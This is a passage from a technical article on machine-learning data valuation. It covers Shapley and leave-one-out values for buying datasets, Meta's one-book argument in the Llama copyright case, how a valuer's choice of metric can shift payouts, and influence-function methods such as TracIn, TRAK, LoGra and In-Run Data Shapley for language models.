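| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 11.25 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4 | 19.2 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 12 points gained, so a market that used any of the others to divide revenue would have to rescale them first. Putting the weight on small combinations also understates redundancy, which does not show up until the buyer has at least one of the overlapping datasets. That hardly matters when the aim is to find mislabelled examples, which do harm in almost any combination, but it overstates what the company would get from buying both A and B.

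### Choosing which data to buy

Early results suggested that Shapley values were a good guide to which data to keep. Ghorbani and Zou took three datasets with some wrong labels and inspected the examples in order of value, starting with the lowest. They found the errors with the fewest inspections when they used Shapley values. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, but were about as good as inspecting at random for the other two models.

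Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources of data. UK Biobank, a large British health study, collected its records at 22 centres, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Across the study, older people were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham the ages of people with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this made Nottingham's records misleading for predicting diagnoses at the other centres.

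A third experiment more closely resembles buying data. Ghorbani and Zou had a training set of 1,000 patients and a pool of 2,000 more they could add. They trained a second model to predict a patient's Shapley value from the patient's record, then added new patients in order of predicted value. Accuracy rose faster than when they added patients at random or ranked them by leave-one-out values. But the predictions used the new patients' diagnoses as well as their other details, so a buyer using this method would have to see the data before paying for it.

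Yet in the A, B, C example, if the company can afford only two datasets, choosing the two with the highest Shapley values gives it the worst pair. Those are A and B, which together score 60 percent, while C with either of the others scores 62. Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values also favor A and B. Leave-one-out values happen to give a good pair, because C ranks first and the other two tie. But if the company could afford only one dataset, choosing by leave-one-out value would lead it to buy C, which scores 55 percent alone, when A or B would score 60.

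Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that Shapley values alone are not enough, in general, to tell which of two sets of data scores higher. Any procedure that uses only these values has one accuracy when the first set is at least as good and another when the second is better. If each is measured for the least favourable utility function, the two add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin achieves.

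Very different utility functions can have identical Shapley values. Imagine three unrelated datasets that add 4.5, 4.5 and 3 points, whatever else the buyer has. Their Shapley values are the same as those of A, B and C, but here the first two make the best pair. A buyer who knows only the values can't tell which case applies, because the calculation has reduced eight scores to three numbers. Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

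The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves room for Shapley values to work well on particular kinds of data. Wang and colleagues identify two. In the first, the collection is a mixture of good and bad data, and replacing a bad item with a good one never lowers the score. The highest Shapley values then pick out exactly the good items. In the second, the utility function has the form

$$V(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

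where each dataset has a fixed weight w and f is an increasing function. The score then depends only on the total weight. This allows for diminishing returns, because f can flatten out, but not for overlap between particular datasets. The scores of A, B and C cannot fit it. C alone scores less than B alone, so C must have the smaller weight. A and C would then have less total weight than A and B and could not score higher, but they do.

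Experiments by Wang and colleagues agree with the theory. They trained logistic regression on several datasets, treating each example as a separate player, and flipped some of the labels. On clean data, the examples with the highest Shapley values did slightly better or slightly worse than an average random subset of the same size, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When a large share of the labels was wrong, the examples with the highest values matched or beat the best random subset. The chosen examples were scored on the same validation data used to calculate the values. This favours Shapley values, so the poor results on clean data are more convincing.

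They also propose a check that needs no extra training. The valuer fits the formula above to some of the scores already collected for the Shapley calculation and sees how well it predicts the rest. In 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped, selection was good when the formula fit closely, but could be good or bad when it fit poorly. The check is also less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

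Datasets from professional sellers are more likely to overlap than to be full of wrong labels, so a ranking by Shapley value is probably a poor guide to what to buy. It is better to buy one dataset at a time and measure the rest again after each purchase. The company would start with A, which adds 10 points, then find that B adds nothing more and C adds 2. This takes five training runs after the baseline. The method can fail when datasets are useful only in combination, because none of them would look worth buying first. The support tickets, chats and code history of a defunct company might be like this.

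### The value of a single book

In 2023 a group of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on pirated copies of their books. Part of Meta's defence was a leave-one-out argument. In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta said that language models need enormous amounts of text and that any one book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". It concluded that the plaintiffs' books had no significant economic value as training data and that no market for licensing them could form. According to *Vanity Fair*, one of Meta's expert witnesses estimated that a single book changed performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 percent, no different from noise.

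The claim about a single book is plausible, and it would be very hard to refute by experiment, because nobody trains a large language model enough times to measure the effect of one book. If repeated runs on the same data varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, Meta would need more than 500 runs with the book and another 500 without it to bring the standard error down to half of a 0.06-point effect.

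Books can be worth a lot together even when removing any one of them changes little. A and B each have a leave-one-out value of zero, but removing both lowers the score by 7 points. This can also happen with books that aren't copies but teach a model similar things. Suppose 100,000 comparable books together raise a score by 5 points, and nearly all of that gain is there after the first 50,000. Removing any one book changes almost nothing. The Shapley value of each is 0.00005 points, which is also far too small to measure, but the 100,000 Shapley values add up to the full 5 points, while the leave-one-out values would add up to much less.

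Meta's conduct suggests that it considered books valuable in bulk. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes books as especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and well written. A Meta employee called them the best resource the team could think of, and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta first downloaded LibGen, a large pirate library, to find out whether the collection was worth training on.

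Meta also had to justify copying whole books. According to the US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the court accepted that copying on this scale was reasonably necessary because language models work better with more high-quality material. This reasoning is consistent with Meta's claim about single books only because a collection can be worth much more than the sum of its books' leave-one-out values.

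The court ruled for Meta in June 2025. The judge held that copyright law does not entitle authors to the market for licensing their work as training data, and that the 13 authors who sued had offered no evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books. The decision did not depend on how much a book improves a model. The ruling binds only those 13 authors, and the judge added that training on copyrighted work without permission will be illegal in many circumstances.

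How much an author can charge depends partly on who else is selling. An author who negotiates alone has little bargaining power, because Meta can leave out any one book with almost no drop in the model's score. A group that controlled most of the books in a genre could withhold all of them, so its bargaining power would depend on the drop in score without the whole group. In its account of its failed talks, Meta likewise says that some publishers had too few titles to make a deal useful. But individual authors usually hold the rights to license their books for AI training, and the court found that no organisation licenses them collectively. The HarperCollins deal, at $2,500 per book, shows that a buyer will sometimes pay for books whose leave-one-out values are presumably just as small.

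## How the valuer's choices change the result

The four axioms determine how to divide a gain, but the valuer chooses how to measure it. If the valuer scores the same models differently, Shapley's rule gives different values, which satisfy the axioms equally well.

Take the company that pays $1,800 for datasets A, B and C. It uses the model trained on all three, which scores 62 percent, and none of these ways of scoring the combinations changes that model:

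| How the valuer scores the combinations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as measured | $675 | $675 | $450 |
| A single dataset counts as no improvement | $550 | $550 | $700 |
| Each point above 60 percent counts five times | $525 | $525 | $750 |

C earns the least in the first row and the most in the other two. A valuer could defend any of the three rows, because one dataset might be too little for a reliable score, and the company's customers might care mainly about the last few points.

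Diehl and Wilson (2025) point out in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that the task only determines how to train on the full dataset. A Shapley value also needs scores for thousands of smaller subsets that nobody would use in practice, and the valuer has to make up rules for those.

### Choices that leave the model unchanged

The effect of the valuer's choices is clearest for very small subsets. Diehl and Wilson imagine a firm that plans its inventory with a linear regression on 1,000 records and 100 input variables. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. For those subsets, the valuer could switch to ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and works with any number of records, or decide that nobody would buy stock on so little evidence and give them the same score as no data. The Shapley value gives every subset size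 the same total weight, so this choice affects about a tenth of the weight in each record's value, even though it doesn't change the model the firm uses. Valuers can also make this choice without noticing. OpenDataVal, a public package for data valuation, ignores subsets with fewer than five observations by default.

The scale of the score also affects how much credit data receives. A valuer might judge a regression model by its mean squared error or by the square root of that error. Both rank models in the same order, so a developer would pick the same model with either. But cutting the root error from 10 to 8 lowers the mean squared error by 36, while cutting the root error from 4 to 2 lowers the mean squared error by only 12. Mean squared error therefore gives relatively more credit than its root does to data that improves a poor model.

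For a classifier, the valuer also has to decide how bad a false positive is. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit:

$$\text{NB} = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

T is the rate of true positives, F is the rate of false positives, and p sets how heavily a false positive counts against the model. At p = 0.5, one false positive cancels one true positive, and at p = 0.6 it cancels one and a half. Suppose that, whatever other data the model has, hospital X's records add 10 true positives and 6 false positives per 1,000 patients, while hospital Y's add 6 and 3. At p = 0.5, X is worth 4 and Y is worth 3. At p = 0.6, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 1.5. X's share of the payment falls from 57 to 40 percent, even though the classifier makes the same predictions in both cases.

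### How far the values move

Diehl and Wilson tested each choice separately, on three classification tasks and two regression tasks. They used mostly medical and social data and trained simple models (logistic regression and ridge regression). They varied the size below which a subset gets an untrained model's score, up to a tenth of the dataset. They also compared squared error with its square root on the regression tasks, and tried 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6 on the classification tasks. For every data point, they recorded the gap between its most and least favourable results.

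Payouts were scaled so that the average data point earns 1. On a credit dataset, the choice of small-subset rule alone could change the median point's payout by about 5, and some payouts by as much as 15. In a test on 100 random groups, each with a tenth of the points, a valuer could also raise a group's total payout, so gains and losses within a group do not fully cancel out.

Many valuers only use the ranking, for example to discard the lowest tenth of the data. Across all the datasets and choices, between 2 and 5 percent of data points would be kept under one specification and discarded under another, which is a lot when only 10 percent are discarded. When the choice is between squared error and its root, each point that is no longer discarded is replaced by another, so 10 to 25 percent of the discarded points would be different.

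Banzhaf values, which weight all subsets equally, are much less sensitive to the small-subset rule than Shapley values, because nearly all subsets of a large dataset contain about half its data points. Changing the other two choices moved the Banzhaf and Shapley rankings by about the same amount.

Leave-one-out values are less sensitive to some of these choices. They depend only on the full dataset and on subsets with one point missing, so the small-subset rule doesn't affect them. Taking the root of the error can't change their ranking either, because it keeps those subsets' scores in the same order. But they still vary with the penalty for false positives.

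### Searching for a favourable specification

A dishonest valuer could use this freedom to favour particular contributors. The simplest method is to list a few defensible utility functions, calculate the values under each, and report whichever set of values pays those contributors the most. The chosen function would look reasonable to anyone who checked it, so the manipulation would be hard to detect. Diehl and Wilson consider it one of the hardest kinds to detect.

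They also prove that the search takes little computation compared with calculating the values. To compare rules for small subsets, the valuer can save the average scores for each subset size and recombine them instead of training again for every cutoff. If each size can have its own rule, the valuer can pick the best rule for each size separately instead of trying all the combinations. For net benefit, semivalues are additive, so a group's total value changes in a straight line as the weight on false positives rises. The best result is therefore always at one of the two ends of the permitted range, and the valuer only has to check those. The proofs cover a group's total value but not its ranks.

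Data preparation can also change the values. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, deleted entries from nine complete tables and dealt with the gaps in 12 common ways, such as filling in the average or dropping the column. In one table, the Shapley rankings under two of these methods had a correlation of only 0.32, and Banzhaf rankings shifted as well. Some of this may be sampling error, because the Shapley values were estimates. Naggita and LaChance warn that a buyer who controls such steps could lower what it pays data owners.

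Even the choice of random seed can change the result. Wang and Jia valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, five times, using a different training seed each time. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.04 for Shapley values and almost exactly zero for leave-one-out values. A valuer who can repeat the calculation in private could rerun it until the result suits a favoured contributor.

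### Accuracy against F1

Noise like this also makes Diehl and Wilson's results harder to interpret. They estimated values from random samples of subsets, so part of the gap between a point's best and worst results could be sampling error. To rule this out, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, fixed the training procedure and the test set and reused the same random orders of the data for every metric, so that only the scoring changed.

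They compare accuracy with F1, a score that balances how many of the positive cases a classifier finds against how many of its positive predictions are right. Either is a normal choice for a yes-or-no task. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings for five of their eight datasets, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
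| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

With Shapley values on the credit data, the valuer's choice reverses the order of nearly three quarters of all pairs of points. Five repetitions with new random orders gave almost the same correlation, so chance does not explain the reversals. On the breast data, the choice has little effect.

Tamine and colleagues explain the difference with geometry. Let λ be the share of test cases that a model correctly calls positive, and γ the share that it calls positive, correctly or not. Accuracy is then a constant plus 2λ − γ. Because semivalues are additive, a data point's value under accuracy is twice its value for λ minus its value for γ. We can therefore plot each data point with its values for λ and γ as coordinates and rank the points by how far they lie in the direction (2, −1).

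Changing the metric turns the arrow, and two points swap ranks when the arrow turns past perpendicular to the line between them. If all the points lie on one line, the ranking stays the same until the arrow turns past perpendicular to that line, and then it reverses completely. If the points are scattered, almost any turn swaps some of them. F1 is a ratio, so it fits this picture only approximately, with an arrow in the direction (1, 0), about 27 degrees from accuracy's. In tests, this approximation misordered about 2 percent of pairs or fewer.

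The robustness measure is the average angle, over all starting directions, that the arrow must turn before a chosen number of pairs swap. Tamine and colleagues divide it by 45 degrees, the largest average possible, so it runs from 0 to 1. The Titanic experiment has 100 training points and so 4,950 pairs. For 500 swaps, Shapley values score 0.058, a turn of less than 3 degrees, while Banzhaf values score 0.44, or about 20 degrees. For comparison, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 turns the arrow by about 4 degrees, if we count true and false positives as shares of all test cases. Calculating the measure takes no further training once the valuer has the values for λ and γ, so there is little reason to leave it out.

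Banzhaf values usually score higher than Shapley values because their points lie closer to a line. On the Titanic data, a point's contributions to λ and to γ are most closely aligned in middle-sized subsets, where Banzhaf values put most of their weight. But Banzhaf values did worse than Shapley values on the Pol data. When Tamine and colleagues compared accuracy with log-loss, a common metric that doesn't fit the geometry, none of the eight Banzhaf correlations was above 0.38. Diehl and Wilson also found that Banzhaf rankings moved about as much as Shapley rankings when p changed, so switching to Banzhaf values looks like a partial remedy at best.

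### Limiting the valuer's freedom

The obvious safeguard is to fix the specification before anyone calculates a value. Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties could agree on one, that standards for each field could narrow the options, or that valuers could record how they built the utility function. Naggita and LaChance propose a standard card that documents the data preparation, model, metric and test data, and fill one in for a dataset of handwritten digits. Neither paper tests whether its proposals prevent manipulation. The valuer would have to commit to a specification before receiving the data, because otherwise it could try many in private and commit to the one whose result it preferred. Even an honest valuer would still have no principled way to choose a specification.

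Valuers could instead report a range of values under several utility functions. Researchers have tested parts of this idea. The robustness measure was generally low on the datasets where changing the metric reordered the points, so a valuer can treat a low score as a sign that a single ranking is unreliable. Diehl and Wilson also praise a 2021 study by Tang and colleagues that repeated its valuation with other models and test sets. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) estimates a mean and a variance for each data provider, but the variation comes from drawing different records, not from changing the utility function. A range would show contributors how much their data's value depends on the valuer's choices, but someone would still have to choose a payment within it. The valuer could also make the range look narrow by leaving out utility functions that would widen it.

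Correcting the values afterwards seems less promising. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that adding noise to the test cases pulls Shapley values towards zero, and proposed a correction that restores the original spread. The correction works on small nearest-neighbour problems, but it needs the spread and the share of positive values from the clean test set, and a valuer who had those could use the clean values instead.

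Valuing whole datasets instead of single data points might help more. One licensed archive may be enough to train on, unlike three data points, so the rule for tiny subsets could matter less in a real market. Neither Diehl and Wilson nor Tamine and colleagues tested this, because they valued only single data points in small problems. Tamine and colleagues trained on 100 examples for classification and 300 for regression, and Diehl and Wilson's main experiments can run on a laptop in less than a day. The valuer would also have to decide what counts as one dataset. This matters because a provider can inflate its value by splitting its data among shell companies, as Lee, Liu and colleagues show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*.

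The choice of metric would matter even then. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that when there are many sellers and the utility function is smooth, a dataset's Shapley value is roughly proportional to

$$n_i\,\langle \nabla F(\mu^*),\ \mu_i - \mu^* \rangle$$

Here nᵢ is the number of examples in the dataset, μᵢ is their average in a suitable mathematical representation, and μ* is the average for the whole market. The gradient ∇F is the direction in which moving the average would raise the utility fastest. A dataset has a high value if it is large and its average differs from the market's in that direction. A different utility function has a different gradient, so the same dataset can be valuable under one metric and harmful under another.

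## Influence functions: estimating a dataset's effect without retraining

Leave-one-out and Shapley values need a new training run for every combination of data they compare, which takes too much computation for a large language model. With influence functions, the valuer trains the model once, uses calculus to find how fast the test loss would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, and extrapolates from that rate to estimate the effect of removing the example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to apply it to modern machine-learning models.

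### From an example's weight to the test loss

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The minimum moves slightly, and the aim is to find out how far. At any minimum the gradient is zero. At the old parameters the gradient of the average loss is still zero, so all that remains is the gradient of the new term, εg_z, where g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters must move until the gradient of the average loss cancels it. For a small move Δθ, that gradient changes by HΔθ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting HΔθ + εg_z to zero gives

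$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$$

The test loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this move. Its rate of change as ε grows is the influence of z:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\varepsilon} = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Removing z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the estimated change in test loss after removal is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

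If the result is positive, the test loss would rise without the example, so the example was useful. For a target task with many test cases, the valuer averages their gradients to get g_test.

The training gradient g_z is large when the model fits the example badly. If the model fits it perfectly, the gradient is zero and removing the example changes nothing. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Removing an example hardly moves the parameters in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain them, but it can move them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The test gradient then determines how much the shift matters for the task.

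Leaving out the inverse Hessian can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and using the full influence function, they found that many of the 7s in the training set made the model worse at recognising a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help, because pixel values are never negative and so all the dot products between images had the same sign.

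"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also uses the method to trace a model's mistakes to particular training records. The researchers removed 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital from a dataset of diabetic patients. This left four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

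### The estimate for a simple average

For example, a model might fit a single number, θ, to the values 2, 4, 6 and 12. The loss on each value x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the mean, 6. The test value is 3, so the test loss is ½(6 − 3)², or 4.5.

The gradient of the loss on 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, the test gradient is 6 − 3 = 3, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated effect of removing 12 on the test loss is therefore ¼ × 3 × (−6) = −4.5. Retraining on the other three values gives a mean of 4 and a test loss of 0.5, so the actual change is −4.0.

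| Value removed | New mean | Actual change in test loss | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 4 | 6.67 | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | −4.0 | −4.5 |

The estimate for 12 is close because two errors partly cancel. The formula moves θ by −1.5 instead of the actual −2 because it ignores the extra weight each remaining value gets once 12 is removed. It also uses the initial slope of the test loss for the whole move, but the slope flattens as θ approaches 3. For 2 and 4 the errors add up, because removing either value moves θ away from 3 and the slope gets steeper. With thousands of examples, each removal is a much smaller change, so both errors usually shrink.

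### Why large networks need approximations

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill 128 exabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided building it by solving iteratively for the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient. This requires only products of the Hessian with a vector, which take about as much computation as ordinary gradients. After that, scoring each training example requires only its own gradient and a dot product.

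Even this takes too much storage and computation for a language model. Each gradient is as large as the model, or 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters, so the valuer cannot store one for every training example. Calculating them all takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training. For pretraining data, this often costs more than $1 million, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), and a valuer who had not stored the gradients would have to pay that again for each new set of tests.

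K-FAC is one way to shrink the Hessian. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices together have 34 million entries, compared with 280 trillion in the part they replace. EK-FAC is a more accurate variant that needs another pass through the data.

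The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum, and its loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian may then have no inverse or a misleading one. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal.

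Damping makes the calculation stable but changes what it estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that for neural networks, influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This function roughly describes what would happen if a developer adjusted the finished model to give one example less weight, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its outputs on the training data. The adjusted model can differ from one trained from scratch without the example.

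### TracIn: following the training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, did without the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, goes back through the training run and credits each example with the fall in test loss at the steps that used it. To a first approximation, the score is

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t\,:\,z \text{ used at step } t} \eta_t\; g_{\text{test}}^{(t)} \cdot g_z^{(t)}$$

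where η is the learning rate and the model's parameters at step t determine both gradients. In the example of the mean, suppose a step with a learning rate of 0.1 uses the value 12 when θ is 6. It moves θ to 6.6 and raises the test loss by 1.98. The formula gives a score of 0.1 × 3 × (−6) = −1.8, which means an estimated rise of 1.8.

Replaying every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up the dot products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. The valuer needs to store only these copies, but has to calculate the gradients at each one. This version assumes that the run used each example exactly once between checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that a checkpoint from the middle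 of training came closer to the full calculation than the last checkpoint, because by the end the loss had flattened and the gradients were small.

The same calculation can score an example the model has never seen, by estimating what the example would have contributed if the run had used it at each checkpoint. A buyer could therefore use its own saved checkpoints to score a seller's records, if the seller let the buyer compute gradients on those records.

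Unlike leave-one-out values, TracIn scores give each copy of an example credit for the training steps that used it. In the earlier example of datasets A and B, the two copies would share the credit for what the model learned from them, although one could get more depending on the order of training.

### TRAK and LoGra: storing compressed gradients

A valuer could calculate gradients once and store them if they were much shorter. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) implies that dot products between the shortened gradients will probably be close to those between the originals.

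TRAK first approximates the trained network with a linear model whose inputs are the gradients. It shortens these gradients and then uses a standard influence formula for logistic regression. With φ for a shortened gradient and Φ for the table of all of them, the score of training example i is

$$\phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The small matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. The probability the model gives to the correct answer is p, so examples the model has already learned get little weight. TRAK then averages its results over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero. Averaging reduces the effect of the random seed. Training on random subsets also helps with duplicates, since some of the models are trained on only one of the copies.

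TRAK therefore still needs some retraining, though Park and colleagues used about a hundredth of the computation of an older method that fits scores to the results of thousands of training runs. TRAK is also hard to use with language models, because shortening the gradients of a model with 8 billion parameters to about 4,000 numbers would take a random matrix of 128 terabytes.

LoGra, a method from Choe and colleagues, cuts that to about 1 gigabyte. The gradient for a layer's weights is a sum of products of two much smaller vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Training calculates both anyway. LoGra shortens the two vectors before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. It works from a single finished model.

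Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. EK-FAC stored only 89 gigabytes but had to recalculate the training gradients for every batch of tests. Scoring the whole collection against 256 test outputs with EK-FAC would have taken about 11,300 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost about $45,000 at the prices Choe and colleagues quote. At the speeds they measured, LoGra would need about 59 hours to store the gradients and less than 2 more for each set of 256 outputs. Storage then becomes the main constraint, because at the same rate the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 would fill about 52,000 terabytes.

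### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) estimates Shapley values while the model trains. At each training step, it defines the utility of a subset of the batch as how far the test loss would have fallen if the step had used only that subset. Because Shapley values are additive, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values at each step. The values of all the examples add up to the total fall in test loss, which makes them convenient for dividing money.

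To a first approximation, an example's Shapley value at one step is the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the test gradient. This is the same as its TracIn score. A more accurate version subtracts a term for the other examples in the batch:

$$\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_z \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^{\top} H_{\text{test}} \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} g_j$$

H_test is the Hessian of the test loss. The extra term lowers the value of examples that duplicate one another. In the earlier example of the mean, θ is 6 and the learning rate is 0.1. If each step sums the gradients of its examples, a batch containing only the value 2 makes that example worth 1.12. If the batch contains two copies of 2, each is worth 1.04. The simpler formula gives 1.2 for each example in both cases. The correction applies only within a batch, so it does not directly compare copies that the model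 sees at different steps.

The dot products take almost no extra computation because the method calculates them from quantities that training already produces. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the simpler version was nearly as fast as ordinary training, and the corrected version took about twice as long. The simpler version's estimate of the change in loss at a step was generally within 10 percent of the true figure, and the corrected version's was within 4 percent.

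Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a version of the Pile, a public collection of text, that leaves out copyrighted material and covers 16 kinds of source. They added up the values of the texts from each source, using a mathematical text as the test. Scientific papers from the online archive arXiv accounted for a far larger share of the total value than of the text. General web pages helped for the first few steps and then did harm, so their total value was almost zero. The value of a dataset therefore depends on when the model sees it. When the test texts came from the whole collection, about 16 percent of the training texts had negative values, and a model retrained without them reached the same test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps.

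In-Run Data Shapley requires the valuer to choose the target task before training starts, or else save checkpoints and accept an approximation. Unlike the original Shapley value, it doesn't estimate how a model would perform if it had never seen a dataset, because each step starts from parameters that training on the full collection produced. If one dataset teaches basic algebra and a later one can then teach calculus, the later dataset gets the credit for the progress in calculus.

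The formulas above also assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated Shapley values by retraining with each optimizer and found a correlation of 0.06 between the two sets. Noise could explain much of the low correlation, because Wang and Jia had found almost no agreement between Shapley rankings from runs that differed only in the training seed.

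Ding and colleagues adapted the calculation to the Adam optimizer. Their scores had a correlation of more than 0.99 with measured contributions, and training ran at about 95 percent of its normal speed while computing them. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper reports the older scores' correlation as 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another.

### Methods in use in 2026

Recent research on language models mostly uses compressed gradients from a single finished model, as LoGra does. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three current methods. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar two compressed gradients are. TrackStar builds a substitute for the Hessian from the compressed gradients. The third method is K-FAC, adapted to compressed gradients. All three are available in Bergson, an open-source library released in 2026.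 *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents another library for large language models.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives more exact estimates by differentiating through the entire training run, but Sindlinger and colleagues left it out because it scales poorly to large numbers of test questions. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the methods that need less computation was best on every task. Even in research, scoring a whole dataset often takes too much computation. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens but scored only samples of about 5 million sentences.

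### Adding up scores to value a dataset

To value a whole dataset, a valuer adds up the scores of its examples, which is quick because the sum depends only on the dataset's total gradient. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) gives the equivalent sum for TracIn. But *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores add up only because the method is a linear approximation, and that the effects of actual retraining do not add up this way.

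Removing the values 2 and 4 together in the example of the mean shows how large the error can be. Their influence estimates add up to a rise of 4.5 in test loss, but the mean goes from 6 to 9 and the test loss rises by 13.5. Removing half the data doubles the weight of each remaining value, so θ moves twice as far as estimated. The test loss also gets steeper as θ increases, which adds to the error.

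Overlap between examples can make the error much worse. Suppose 20 identical examples each have a loss of ½(θ − 1)², and a penalty of ½θ² draws θ towards zero. Training on all 20 gives a θ of about 0.95 and training on none gives 0, so the group's real effect is about 0.95. The estimated effect of removing one example is only about 0.002, because the other 19 keep θ near 0.95, and the 20 estimates add up to about 0.045. With only one such example, θ would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.25. Adding copies therefore raises the group's real effect from 0.5 to about 0.95 but lowers its estimated effect from 0.25 to about 0.045.

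Summed scores can make overlapping data look almost worthless to a developer that already has it, but far too valuable to a buyer that scores it before training on it. With θ at 0, each of the 20 examples appears to raise θ by 1, for a total of 20, but together they would raise it by only 0.95. Similarly, a company that owned neither A nor B might estimate that each would add 10 points and expect 20 from the pair, although the pair would add only 10.

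Adding up the influence estimates for individual examples can still rank groups of examples well. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data for simple classifiers, which lack the complications of neural networks. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, though the estimates were usually too small. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimated and actual effects had opposite signs, and they could not fully explain why the estimates worked so much better on real data.

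Influence functions can also estimate what individual contributors add to a dataset. In one collection of sentence pairs, the number of examples a person had written did not predict the summed influence of those examples, so paying per example would have poorly reflected what each person added. Contributors who improved the model on some genres of text made it worse on others.

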